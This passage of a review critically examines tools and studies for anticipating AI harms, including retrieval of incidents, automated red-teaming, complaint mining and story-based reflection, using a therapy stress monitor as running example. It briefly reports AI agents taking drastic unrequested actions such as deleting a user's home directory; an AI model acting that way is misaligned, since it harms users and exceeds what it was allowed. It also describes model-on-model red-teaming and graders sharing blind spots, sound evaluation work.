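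Developers and media professionals lost confidence after reading either a RiskRAG report or an ordinary model card. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, and the paper concludes that RiskRAG makes people more cautious, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies also used a low standard of comparison, because RiskRAG outperformed ordinary model cards but was never tested against a premortem.

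RiskLens, a newer tool, looks only for past incidents that could repeat themselves in a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built it on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 product listings. GPT-4o reads the product description and fills in eight features from fixed lists, including the type of technology, the area of use and the main group of users. A small ranking model then scores every incident:

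score = σ(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₈m₈ + w₉s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The similarity of the two descriptions is *s*, the *w*s are weights that the model learned in training, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology counts most, with a weight of 1.18, and a shared way of interacting with users counts least of the eight, at 0.49. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents. For each one, a language model writes a scenario for the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

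Tang and colleagues compared this ranking with a simpler one that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged the RiskLens incident more relevant in 86.2% of 246 comparisons across 50 products that the ranking model had not seen, and in 85.3% of comparisons across 150 products from the following twenty months. After a user study, the researchers added 13 features, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the figure rose to 91.4%. But they had also rewritten the judging criteria using comments from the same study, so the increase doesn't show that the new version finds better incidents.

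This evaluation relies on GPT-4o at every stage. GPT-4o filled in the features, rated the relevance of the 50,000 examples used to train the ranking model, and judged the results. The main check was a sample of 50 comparisons, which one author judged and a second verified, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 86%. The user study had 21 participants who already knew AI well. They rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group, so spending an hour thinking about risk might have had the same effect.

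The results for ExploreGen, RiskRAG and RiskLens all come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so current models may do better. However, when Tirupathi and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on whether a given risk applies to a given product, it tended to answer yes. They used 200 real incidents, rewritten as products that had not yet failed, and 120 product-risk pairs from ChatGPT in which the risk was not supposed to apply. Even when the prompt stated that the risk did not apply, GPT-OSS-120B predicted it for 55 of those 120 pairs.

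The researchers' own tool, LITMUS, breaks a statement about a risk into smaller claims, searches the web for evidence on each and estimates how likely the evidence is to support them. It raised 11 false alarms, fewer than the plain model. When the prompt stated that the risk did apply, however, LITMUS raised 33 and the plain model 32. A company that relies on a plain model may therefore get a long list that labels nearly everything a risk.

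### The stress monitor's list

The table shows what a generation tool and a retrieval tool might return if the makers of the stress monitor entered this sentence: "An app that analyses a patient's voice and face during remote therapy and shows the therapist a stress score from 0 to 10." The entries are invented, but the two incidents are real cases from the RiskLens collection.

| Entry | Family | Specific to this app? |
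|---|---|---|
| Exposes patients' health data in a breach | Generation | No, it fits any health app |
| Works less well for groups missing from the training data | Generation | No, it fits any health app that learns from data |
| Leads therapists to trust the score over their own judgement | Generation | Partly, it fits any app that gives clinicians a score |
| Lets an employer who pays for therapy see which staff are under stress | Generation | Yes |
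| Reads a relaxed face and a steady voice as calm when a patient is hiding distress | Generation | Yes |
| Scores patients less accurately if they don't speak English (from the cards of similar speech models) | Retrieval | No, it fits any app that analyses speech |
| Character AI users could see other people's private conversations, so strangers might see a patient's sessions | Retrieval | No, it fits any health app that stores conversations |
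| The company naviHealth used AI to deny cover for care after a hospital stay, so an insurer might stop paying for patients with low scores | Retrieval | Yes, although the incident itself would match many health apps |

The entry about hiding distress is the most valuable one on the list because it identifies whose voices to record, which a generic entry like "works less well for groups missing from the training data" does not. The generic entries are all true, and they would still be a useful reminder for a team that had never considered a data breach.

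There is some evidence that a language model could produce that entry. In one of the therapy sessions that Zhao and colleagues simulated, an imaginary tool detects jaw tension, tiny pauses and a flat voice, and gives a stress score of 7.3 out of 10. It also displays a warning that the patient may be masking emotion, which it attributes to a "Southeast Asian expression style". So a model can connect a flat voice with hidden distress, at least when told to act out a session in which culture matters. But a person needs to check the list, because developers who built this warning into the app would be assigning one way of showing emotion to hundreds of millions of people.

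The insurer also appeared in the third ring of the Futures Wheel, several steps from the app. Retrieval found it in one step because something similar had already happened elsewhere.

### Testing a finished system

Once a system runs, software can test it directly. In the framework that Magooda and colleagues built at Microsoft, experts first define a harm and write templates for conversations that might bring it about. One copy of GPT-4 plays the user and follows a template. The system under test replies, and another copy of GPT-4 grades the conversation using the experts' guidelines. Experts also decide which grades count as a failure, for example 7 or more on a ten-point scale of violent content. The result is a defect rate:

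defect rate = conversations that fail ÷ all conversations

In a trial on three unnamed language models, one reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant tests, and the other two in 17.9%. The method works best for comparisons like this. Magooda and colleagues warn that a rate of zero means only that the system passed these particular tests, and that the rates do not estimate how often harm will occur in real use.

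To check the grader, the researchers had people and GPT-4 score 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well each stuck to its source documents. The scores were identical in 60% of cases and within one point in 80.5%. It is hard to know whether this agreement is good, because the researchers had not measured how often two people would agree.

Testers now use stronger models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a set of automated tests meant to supply evidence for the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as graders. The project measures how closely they agree with each other, and how closely each agrees with two people who graded 96 items blind. Public institutes also build tools for this work. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a framework for evaluating language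 models.

As with the speech-recognition tests, someone has to suspect a harm before a machine can test for it. To test the stress monitor, the company would need recordings of people hiding distress, along with reliable information about how they really felt. It would commission these only if someone had already considered that a patient might smile while distressed.

### Mining public complaints

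The fourth family identifies risks after people complain about them. Rowe and colleagues, several of them at Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a recent model they chose partly for its low cost, picked out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, summarised each one and extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar phrases over several rounds and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

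People checked samples at each stage. Of 50 posts that the model had picked out, 35 were about harm from AI. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about harm from AI. The checkers judged 93% of the summaries factually correct. In a sample of 60 posts, 89% of the category labels were right, although the two checkers agreed on only 72% of the posts.

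Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from published frameworks. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of its 24 kinds of risk, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. People rarely post about such harms because they are hard to trace to a particular product.

The posts described harms that are missing from the expert list. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. The number jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, and again in February 2026, when it withdrew GPT-4o permanently. Gig workers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms. Other users reported that AI agents had taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as deleting a user's entire home directory. Rowe and colleagues say complaints appeared in their data within days of a product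 change, much sooner than expert lists or incident databases could record them.

Most of the posts are less dramatic. The largest category, user frustration, makes up 45% of them and includes many routine complaints about usability. Reddit's users are younger, more often male, more American and better educated than the general public. A company could use the method to learn what users of existing mental health apps complain about, but it would hear mainly from this group.

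### Harms that nobody recorded

Critics of retrieval point out that a program can only return what someone has written down. It therefore misses cases that nobody is likely to report, such as the patient who smiles.

The records also favour certain kinds of failure. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 incidents and kept only the 68 conversations that were documented well enough. The harm to the companies that ran the chatbots was damage to reputation in almost 90% of cases. The researchers suspect that their reliance on public reports influenced this figure, since companies can keep other failures private.

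Tirupathi and colleagues concede that the most important risk to flag may be one that has never occurred and that no publication mentions. LITMUS handles such risks badly because, when it finds too little evidence to decide, it gives the same verdict as when the evidence contradicts the risk. It can also find the wrong evidence. The researchers gave it an anonymous description of software from the property company Zillow, which had closed its home-buying business after the software mispredicted prices. LITMUS retrieved papers about highly accurate price predictions and classified the evidence as contradicting the risk.

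Generation has a milder form of the same problem. A language model can combine ideas in new ways, but Herdel and colleagues note that its training data may still limit and bias its output.

For many products, defenders can reasonably reply that most harms resemble earlier ones, even if those came from a different industry. For a digital wallet, RiskLens recommended the incident at Character AI, because both products hold private information that strangers could see. The wallet's makers would probably not have thought to look at a chatbot company. Defenders can also enlarge the record of incidents. RiskLens adds new ones every month, and mining brings in complaints that never reach the news.

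Human memory has similar limits, since people in a workshop also draw on cases they have heard about, but a therapist or a former patient may know something that has never been written down. Retrieval is therefore useful for avoiding known failures but poor at finding harms that nobody has recorded. A larger database won't help with those harms unless someone first notices them.

### Blind spots that machines share

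An automated grader may miss the same problems as the model it grades. Magooda and colleagues raise this objection to their own framework, asking whether a language model that tends to produce a certain kind of harmful text will recognise it. The tests will also underestimate the harm to some groups if the model that plays the user doesn't write the way those groups do. They therefore advise treating the amount of harm the framework finds as a minimum.

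Defenders can answer that recognising a failure is easier than avoiding one. Le Jeune and colleagues gave their 68 failed conversations to ten purpose-built moderation systems and three general language models. The moderation systems detected between 10% and 76% of the failures. GPT-4o detected 90%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 88% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 75%, and all three raised few false alarms. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

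The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. People had already noticed all of these failures, and the instructions listed the types of failure to look for. The false alarms are also hard to interpret, because they occurred on corrected versions of the conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the corrections.

Another remedy is to use graders from different companies, as the EU testing pipeline does. This should catch the quirks of a single model, but it helps less with gaps in what people have written, since the companies train their models on much of the same public text.

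The most direct check is to compare the grades with human ones, but the result depends on which humans a company asks. Magooda and colleagues point out that people with different experiences suffer different harms and would grade the same answer differently. Suppose two models and two human raters watch a recording of the patient's session. If none of them knows that people from her community smile when they are desperate, all four will mark her low score as correct, and the test will show perfect agreement.

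## The case for using AI to prompt human thinking

Advocates of using AI to prompt reflection accept that language models can produce useful material about harm, but they want that material to start people's own reasoning rather than replace it.

A developer can read about hidden distress in the stress monitor's automated list of risks, agree in a second and move on. Software could instead give her a short story about a student who smiles through a therapy session, gets a low stress score and never comes back, then ask her why it happened. If she realises that the app treats a still face as a calm one, she may think of people who aren't in the story, such as patients with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face.

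Zhao and colleagues state this position most clearly. They call their stories "cognitive scaffolds" and leave people to decide which outcomes count as harms and to describe them in their own words.

### Early tools for imagining harms

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built an early tool of this kind, *AHA!* (Anticipating Harms of AI). The user describes a planned AI system, and the program pairs common problematic AI behaviors with the groups of people affected. It turns each pair into a vignette, a short invented scenario. For the stress monitor, one vignette might describe a patient whose score is too low. Crowd workers and language models then describe the harms that could follow. The researchers examined 4,113 harms collected this way.

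The vignettes in *AHA!* don't specify the harm, so whoever completes one has to reason about it. But the developer who uses the tool receives the completed versions, which are much closer to an automated list. *AHA!* evaluates the tool through interviews with researchers in "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the ethics and social effects of AI. Interviews can show whether experts find a tool useful, but not whether it makes anyone better at foreseeing harm.

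*Farsight* did test that. Its tool, built at Google, is for people who make AI applications by writing prompts, the plain-language instructions given to a language model. In a preliminary study with ten such people, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts.

Farsight runs beside the prompt editor. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI incidents and shows a warning symbol that becomes more prominent as the number of similar reports grows. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with related headlines and some uses and harms written by a language model. Another click opens a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected, then to the harms. Users can edit or delete any entry and ask the model to regenerate everything below it. Some boxes contain only a hint, such as "increased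 labor?", for the user to complete.

In the main study, 42 Google employees first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. For a second product, 14 used the full tool, 14 a Lite version without the tree, and 14 a written guide. All 42 then listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Compared with the first exercise, people who had used the full tool named 2.42 more harms on average and those who had used Lite named 3.00 more, while the written guide made almost no difference.

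Participants no longer had the tool in the last exercise, so they can't simply have copied the extra harms from its output. Many also changed how they looked for harms. At first they mostly asked how the model could fail, and later they more often asked who would use the product and for what.

Some participants also combined Farsight's suggestions to identify new risks. Farsight suggested that online moderators might use software that detects abusive posts, and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. One participant connected the two and pointed out that moderators could receive death threats from groups that felt censored.

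It is much less clear whether the extra harms were good ones. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and neither average changed significantly. The raters barely agreed, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so a real change in quality could easily have gone undetected.

If people learn by actively working with AI material, the full version of Farsight should have helped more than the Lite version, since its tree invites users to edit and add harms while Lite mostly gives them things to read. The researchers conclude that the full tool was more effective "across all measures", but Lite users had the larger gain in harms identified without help. Users of the full tool, however, more often began to consider people who never use the product and harms that follow from other harms. With 14 people in each group, it is hard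 to say which version teaches more.

Farsight also upset some participants. One felt anxious because the tool showed possible misuses without offering any way to stop them. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it on harms they can do nothing about.

Other tools use AI output in similar ways. *AI LEGO* (2025) uses a language model to help people who aren't AI developers consider who a design might affect and what those people's lives are like. Tang and colleagues describe BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles so that researchers can consider ones they don't already know about.

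### Stories for developers who see no problem

People who volunteer for a study about the harms of AI may already care about them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), set out to reach developers who don't. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and talking to staff at a technology organisation. Its governance team provided templates, training and coaching, which the data scientists largely ignored. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

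The researchers suspected that news coverage was partly to blame. Developers had heard so much about race and gender bias that they dismissed the whole subject if their product seemed to involve neither. The researchers therefore built software that writes "sticky stories" about a developer's own product, using advice from a business book on what makes ideas memorable. The stories have to be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant and diverse.

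In one of these stories, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. Only one employee uses the accessible lift, so the software learns that it gets little use and keeps postponing its maintenance. Eventually the lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

To write such stories, GPT-4o lists the people a product could affect, including unexpected ones, and pairs each group with several types of harm. It drafts a story for every pair and rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable. A program then groups similar stories together and samples from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones tend to be. The model rewrites these stories again to add detail, then picks the two most severe.

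The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, who looked for harms in their own projects. Everyone did a first task without stories. For a second task on a different set of harms, some read two sticky stories and the others read two plain ones of similar length, written by GPT-4o from a single prompt. Time on the task rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with sticky stories and from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with plain ones. The sticky-story readers added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm in the second task, compared with 0.31 for the plain-story readers.

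One participant, who worked on software that writes code, considered responsible AI irrelevant to that field and spent two minutes on the first task without listing anything. After reading a sticky story, they called it "very implausible" but then conceded that the software could be biased against code written by people who don't use English. A participant who read plain stories picked the most relevant one and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it."

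Both groups read AI-written accounts of harm, so the comparison suggests that how the accounts are written matters a great deal. Whether a language model helps someone think or gives them text to paste into a form depends partly on how it writes.

The task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task, although the plain-story group did the tasks in the same order. Nahar and colleagues also acknowledge that people may take extra time because they are confused. Two months later, only nine people answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter checks on data, but people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply.

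The stories could also give developers a distorted sense of risk, because the software is designed to select surprising and severe events. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 89% of the sticky stories and 98% of the plain ones as relevant to the product. A team that reads about a trapped employee still has to estimate how often lifts would fail.

### Simulating a story before writing it

Zhao and colleagues write their stories differently. They collected 38 ideas for consumer health products from *Wired* articles, product descriptions and medical research papers. GPT-4o wrote a specification for each product and turned it into ten use cases, varying the people and the setting. Each use case has seven parts, which the table shows for MoodCapture, the tool that gives a student in crisis a score of 0.2.

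| Part | MoodCapture example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Looks for early signs of depression in online therapy |
| User | A university therapist |
| Subject | A high-achieving student who hides her distress |
| Context | The tool scores the student's face on camera just before the session |
| Expected benefit | The student gets help early |
| Potential harm | Her distress goes unnoticed and the therapist misses a crisis |
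| Failure trajectory | She smiles to hide suicidal thoughts, the score is low, and the therapist skips the suicide screening |

Next, a language model acts out the use case, playing all the characters. On each turn, a character has private thoughts, performs actions and speaks. The model also plays a "world agent", which determines how the surroundings respond, such as what appears on the screen when the therapist opens a tab in the software. In the MoodCapture simulation, the therapist thinks there is no need to ask about self-harm when the score is low. The student thinks she must keep smiling so nobody guesses how she is.

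The model then condenses the simulation log into a five-sentence story to show, step by step, how an outcome comes about. In another story, software called DeepHeart flags a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps. He explains that his job is strenuous, but the doctor trusts the software and orders unnecessary tests, and the worker loses confidence in his care.

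The method seems to produce better stories. Two graduate students compared its stories with ones that a model had planned and written in one go. They preferred the simulated version 88% of the time when Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote it and 76% of the time when Google's Gemma 3 did. GPT-4o's judgements were similar, and its ratings fell most when the researchers removed the world agent. But these results only measure storytelling, and better stories may not improve anyone's foresight.

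### The trial with 45 people

To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues randomly divided 45 people into three groups. Everyone first took a tutorial of about 15 minutes on AI ethics and model cards. The control group then went straight to the task. The story-only group first read two stories, one in which a health product helped someone and one in which it did harm.

The discussion group explored stories like these in an online chat of about 15 minutes. A language model simulated a moderator, who asked ethical questions, and two experts, such as a doctor and a research scientist, who gave their views. The participant could join in.

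Everyone then filled in part of a model card, describing at least two good uses of a product and two bad ones. For each bad use, they suggested a way to reduce the harm. Two people sorted the harms into types from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

The three groups named similar numbers of harms, but the discussion group named far more types. Several came up only in that group, including economic loss, cultural harms and violence made easier by technology. The benefits they named followed the same pattern.

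### Measuring breadth with Shannon entropy

The researchers measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. The formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers of type *i*, and the sum covers every type that someone named. The result, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the type of a randomly chosen answer.

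Suppose a group gives eight answers about the stress monitor. If all eight concern privacy, the entropy is 0, because every answer is of the same type. If four concern privacy and four concern health, each type has a share of 0.5 and contributes −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit. Two answers in each of four types give 2 bits. Entropy is highest when every type is equally common, and for 17 types the maximum is log₂ 17, about 4.09 bits.

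| Group | Harms named | Types named | Entropy (bits) | Equally common types with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Story only | 69 | 10 | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Story and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.70 | 13.0 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally common types that would give the same spread of answers. That number is 13 for the discussion group and five for the control group.

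However, entropy measures only how spread out the answers are, not whether they are right. If one person in the group with four answers about privacy and four about health switched from privacy to "the app will rig elections", the entropy would rise from 1 bit to 1.41, even though a silly concern had replaced a sensible one. If all eight people had instead recognised that the app will miss patients who hide distress, the entropy would be 0.

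Some answers in this trial may have been irrelevant. One participant mentioned the use of deepfakes, realistic fake videos, to make sexual images of people without their consent. This is a serious harm, but none of the three products in the story groups makes videos. They score emotions from a face, monitor older people with dementia, and estimate the carbohydrates in a meal. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remark to someone who had seen a story, but their table lists the participant's number in the control group, so it is unclear which group the remark came from.

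The discussion group's answers were more widely spread, but fewer of them were about the central risks of a health product. The control group gave 20 answers about harms to health and well-being, while the discussion group gave 11. For losses of service or benefit, the counts were 15 and 10. With the stress monitor, those two types would include harm to the patient whose therapist misses her crisis. Each person wrote only a few examples, so people in the discussion group may have known about these harms and chosen to mention others.

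The researchers reply that breadth is a sign of "reflective scope" and that they don't claim every harm is equally plausible or useful. They argue that concentrating on a few familiar risks at an early stage can make people miss others. That is a reasonable defence of breadth as a first step, but someone would still have to remove the bad ideas, and the trial did not test how well people do that.

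The researchers list 21 types of harm in consumer health, but their results include only the 17 that the discussion group named. Covering "all 17" is therefore less impressive than it sounds. With 21 types, the maximum entropy would be 4.39 bits.

### Did people reflect or repeat?

No group in the trial received an automated list of risks. The trial compared stories with no stories, so its results can't show that automation makes people think less, as Zhao and colleagues fear, or that a story works better than a list. To find out, the researchers would need a fourth group that spent the same time reading a list from a tool like RiskRAG.

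Besides the story, the discussion group had about 15 minutes with a moderator who kept asking questions, and a chat window that offered hints and "what if" scenarios. That could broaden anyone's answers, even without a story. Comparing the story-only group with the control group is cleaner, and the gain there was smaller, at 0.6 bits. But the story-only group also had a different tutorial, with five extra slides about using stories to think about harms.

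More seriously, the language model identifies a harm before any person does. It writes every use case with a potential harm and a failure trajectory, following a prompt that includes the question of what the AI might misread because of someone's background or identity. A participant who reads the MoodCapture story and then writes that the tool could miss hidden distress may just be repeating the story. Participants said the stories had raised overlooked issues, including "masking of feelings", which is very close to the failure in the MoodCapture use case.

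The researchers maintain that their models "do not identify harms", because people interpret the stories and make the judgements. This is hard to reconcile with the seven-part use case. It would be fairer to say that the model proposes one harm and people interpret and judge it. Some people probably did think of harms beyond the one in their story, since each person in the story-only group read one harmful story about one of three products, yet the group named ten types of harm. But the control group named seven types without reading any story.

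The researchers present as further support a repeat of the study with 150 simulated participants, meaning a language model told to answer as people of various ages, ethnicities and backgrounds would. The entropy of the harms rose in the same order, from 1.84 to 2.21 to 3.16 bits. In this version, the discussion group's material included a debate about risks such as cultural bias, and cultural harms appeared 34 times in that group's answers but never in the other two groups. A language model can produce this pattern by drawing on the text it has just received, so a wider spread of answers is weak evidence that people reflected.

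The coding of the answers adds more uncertainty. The two coders' agreement on harms was moderate (kappa = 0.44). The discussion group's lead in types depends on seven that no other group named, and these account for only 15 of its 68 answers. Three of the seven come from a single answer each, so a different coder or one unusually imaginative participant could have noticeably changed the result.

The statistical tests make the result look far more certain than it is. The researchers drew random resamples from the answers they had collected and ran t-tests on the entropies. Comparing the discussion group with the control group gave a t-value of about −686, which is not plausible for 30 people. Drawing more resamples moves the t-value further from zero without adding any information about people.

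The abstract also makes the control group's answers look narrower than they were. It gives 79.1% as the share about privacy and well-being, but in the results that figure also includes loss of service or benefit (24.2%). Privacy (22.6%) and well-being (32.3%) together account for about 55%.

Zhao and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They argue that small samples are enough to find the main themes in what people say. This is sound, but small samples give little support to precise claims about differences between groups. The researchers also argue that having mostly technical participants helps to isolate the effect of the stories. That makes sense for a first comparison, but it leaves open whether stories would help a nurse or a patient. They acknowledge this limit, and also that they measured only short-term reflection and that simulated experts don't represent the full range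 of people with a stake in a product.

A better test of reflection would leave the harm out of the story. The MoodCapture story could stop when the therapist sees the low score, and participants could work out what happens next and who else might be at risk. The vignettes in *AHA!* already leave out the harm, and a trial could ask developers to fill it in before they see what a language model wrote.

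## Which approach finds more risks, and better ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that compare a method with no method, or with a document such as a model card. A few researchers have given people and language models the same product and compared the risks each found. Neither people nor models did better on every measure, partly because a list of risks can be good in several ways.

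### What "better" can mean

| Criterion | What it asks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many distinct risks are on the list? | Splitting one risk into three raises the count |
| Coverage | How much of the range of relevant harms does the list include? | One far-fetched entry per category looks thorough |
| Specificity | Does the risk depend on this product? | A general risk, such as a data breach, may still be the most serious |
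| Plausibility | Could the product really cause this? | Familiar risks tend to seem more plausible |
| Novelty | Is the risk new to the reader? | The answer depends on the reader, and absurd risks are new too |
| Usefulness | Does the risk help someone make a decision? | A risk that helps a regulator may give an engineer nothing to change |

The risk that the stress monitor "works less well for some groups" is plausible but hardly new. The risk that "public trust in psychotherapy collapses" may be new to the developers, but they can't do much about it. The risk that the monitor "reads a relaxed face as calm when a patient is hiding distress" is specific, and the developers can use it to decide which recordings to collect. A method that found only this third risk would score lower on number and coverage, but it might help patients most.

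### The missing answer key

Ideally, researchers would measure coverage as a fraction:

coverage = relevant harms on the list ÷ all relevant harms

Nobody knows the second number. Some harms take decades to appear, and others are never discovered. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes, so a good prediction may look like a false alarm.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. The torpedo experiment scored teams against a historical case, and Tirupathi's team tested software on past incidents, but neither approach can give credit for finding a real risk that nobody recorded. Others use expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated 24 risks over three rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the specialists are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, that 79% of them came from Europe or North America, and that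 the study probably undercounts risks to animals.

Language models don't solve the problem either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says they may match or beat people at some forecasting tasks, but warns that their estimates may be biased where there is little data to check them against.

Most comparisons therefore rely on ratings, in which several people judge how plausible, new or severe each risk seems. Ratings can reveal nonsense and vague wording, but they can't show that a risk is real.

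### Six simulated participants and 84 people

The most detailed comparison is *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), which examines four products at different stages of development. Chatbot companions for lonely people are already widely used. A soft toy that answers children's science questions was in beta release, and a "griefbot", which imitates a dead relative, was in small trials. A "death app" that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers existed only as a concept.

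The researchers had six simulated participants, or agents, work through a Futures Wheel for each product. All ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks rather than benefits.

The agents worked separately. The first two rounds followed the usual procedure, but in the third the agents were asked for "systemic consequences", which the prompt defined as large effects on markets, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Each agent then sorted the consequences it had listed into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicates.

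The researchers ran this process 30 times per product. An average run produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot), representing 27 and 47 distinct risks respectively. Combining runs added new risks at first, but the total levelled off after about 20 runs, so repeatedly running the same model has limited value.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people used an online version of the wheel. The experts included product developers, teachers, psychologists, doctors and nurses. Forty-eight participants worked without AI, and the other 36 could ask for AI suggestions. Six experts and six lay people worked on each product without AI, and the same number worked on each product except the chatbot with AI available. There were also six agents per product. Each participant worked alone.

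The table shows how many risks each group contributed. The figures for agents are the risks that the researchers selected for rating.

| Product | Agents | Experts alone | Lay people alone | Experts with AI | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 25 | 30 | 14 | – | – |
| AI toy | 27 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Griefbot | 32 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 33 |
| Death app | 26 | 7 | 20 | 32 | 23 |

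These numbers come from the appendix and are more favorable to people than those in the main text. The text gives a range of 7 to 17 risks for experts working alone, which leaves out the 30 they found for the chatbot, compared with the agents' 25. For the two more speculative products, experts with AI help also found slightly more risks than the agents. So the agents found more risks than unaided people in most cases, but not for a familiar product or when people had some help.

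### Which risks were systemic

The agents did much better on systemic risks. A separate group of 170 experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working alone, the share ranged from 12% (experts on the griefbot) to 43%. The exception was the death app, where all seven of the experts' risks counted as systemic.

The paper reports inconsistent percentages for people with AI help. The text gives the lowest share as 43%, for the griefbot, but the main figure shows 24% (8 of 33 risks), and the introduction also gives 24% as the minimum.

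The gap shrinks when each expert's judgements are counted individually. The appendix reports these judgements for three products, pooling the experts' risks with the lay people's. Each cell in the next table gives the averages for agents, people alone, and people with AI, in that order. Scores run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| Rating | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged systemic | 86% / 68% / 54% | 78% / 52% / 66% | 78% / 63% / 63% |
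| Likely | 3.79 / 3.71 / 3.46 | 3.71 / 3.12 / 3.75 | 3.79 / 3.81 / 3.69 |
| Severe | 3.69 / 3.44 / 3.26 | 3.68 / 3.40 / 3.45 | 3.78 / 3.54 / 3.47 |
| New to the rater | 2.88 / 3.11 / 2.75 | 2.95 / 2.78 / 2.89 | 2.88 / 2.98 / 2.84 |
| Specific to this product | 3.02 / 3.54 / 3.02 | 2.82 / 2.91 / 3.01 | 2.87 / 3.54 / 2.64 |
| Takes a lot of learning to engage with | 3.60 / 2.54 / 2.90 | 3.63 / 2.75 / 3.24 | 3.65 / 2.95 / 3.44 |
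| Useful for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 / 3.65 | 4.03 / 3.16 / 3.80 | 3.96 / 3.80 / 3.69 |

Here, more than half of the judgements about the risks people wrote were also "systemic". The two measures may differ partly because they cover different sets of risks. The experts rated only 89 of the 287 risks people wrote, so a share such as 8 out of 33 can't be based on these ratings alone.

The agents' and people's risks scored almost the same for novelty, and the largest difference, 0.23 points, favoured people working alone. The agents' risks scored higher for severity in all six comparisons, while people's risks were at least as specific in five of the six and required less learning to engage with in all six. These ratings conflict with the paper's summary, which describes the experts' risks as more likely than the agents', and with the main text, which describes people's risks as more severe. The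 experts' risks may have scored higher for likelihood before the researchers pooled them with the lay people's.

Agents also spread their risks over more topics. Fröhling's team sorted every risk into one of six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal) and measured the spread using Shannon entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents scored from 0.42 for the toy to 0.76 for the death app. The only human group to score higher than the agents on the same system was lay people working alone on the toy, with 0.50. The team writes that people's answers included no political or economic concerns, but the paper's appendix lists several, including four economic risks from experts on the chatbot. Neither the agents nor the 84 people named any environmental risks.

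### What the leaders rejected and added

Seven "domain leaders" examined the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the death app in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. All had worked on related subjects, but four were doctoral students, so "leaders" overstates their seniority. None of the seven knew whether a risk came from an agent or a person.

On average, the leaders judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic. They often disagreed with one another, and for the death app, one accepted 58% and another 92%. They had five reasons for setting a risk aside:

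- It was generic. One leader said that data breaches happen with "anything with AI".
- The product was not a believable cause. Another doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion".
- The wording was too vague, as in "changes in family values".
- It affected individuals rather than society. One leader expected children to find ways round a decline in social skills, because "life will find a way".
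- It looked like a benefit, such as the growth of international health services.

The first and third complaints are about how the agents wrote. The second is more serious because it concerns cause and effect. A chain of three plausible steps can still lead to an implausible outcome, and the prompts encouraged this by requiring agents to state each consequence as a certainty.

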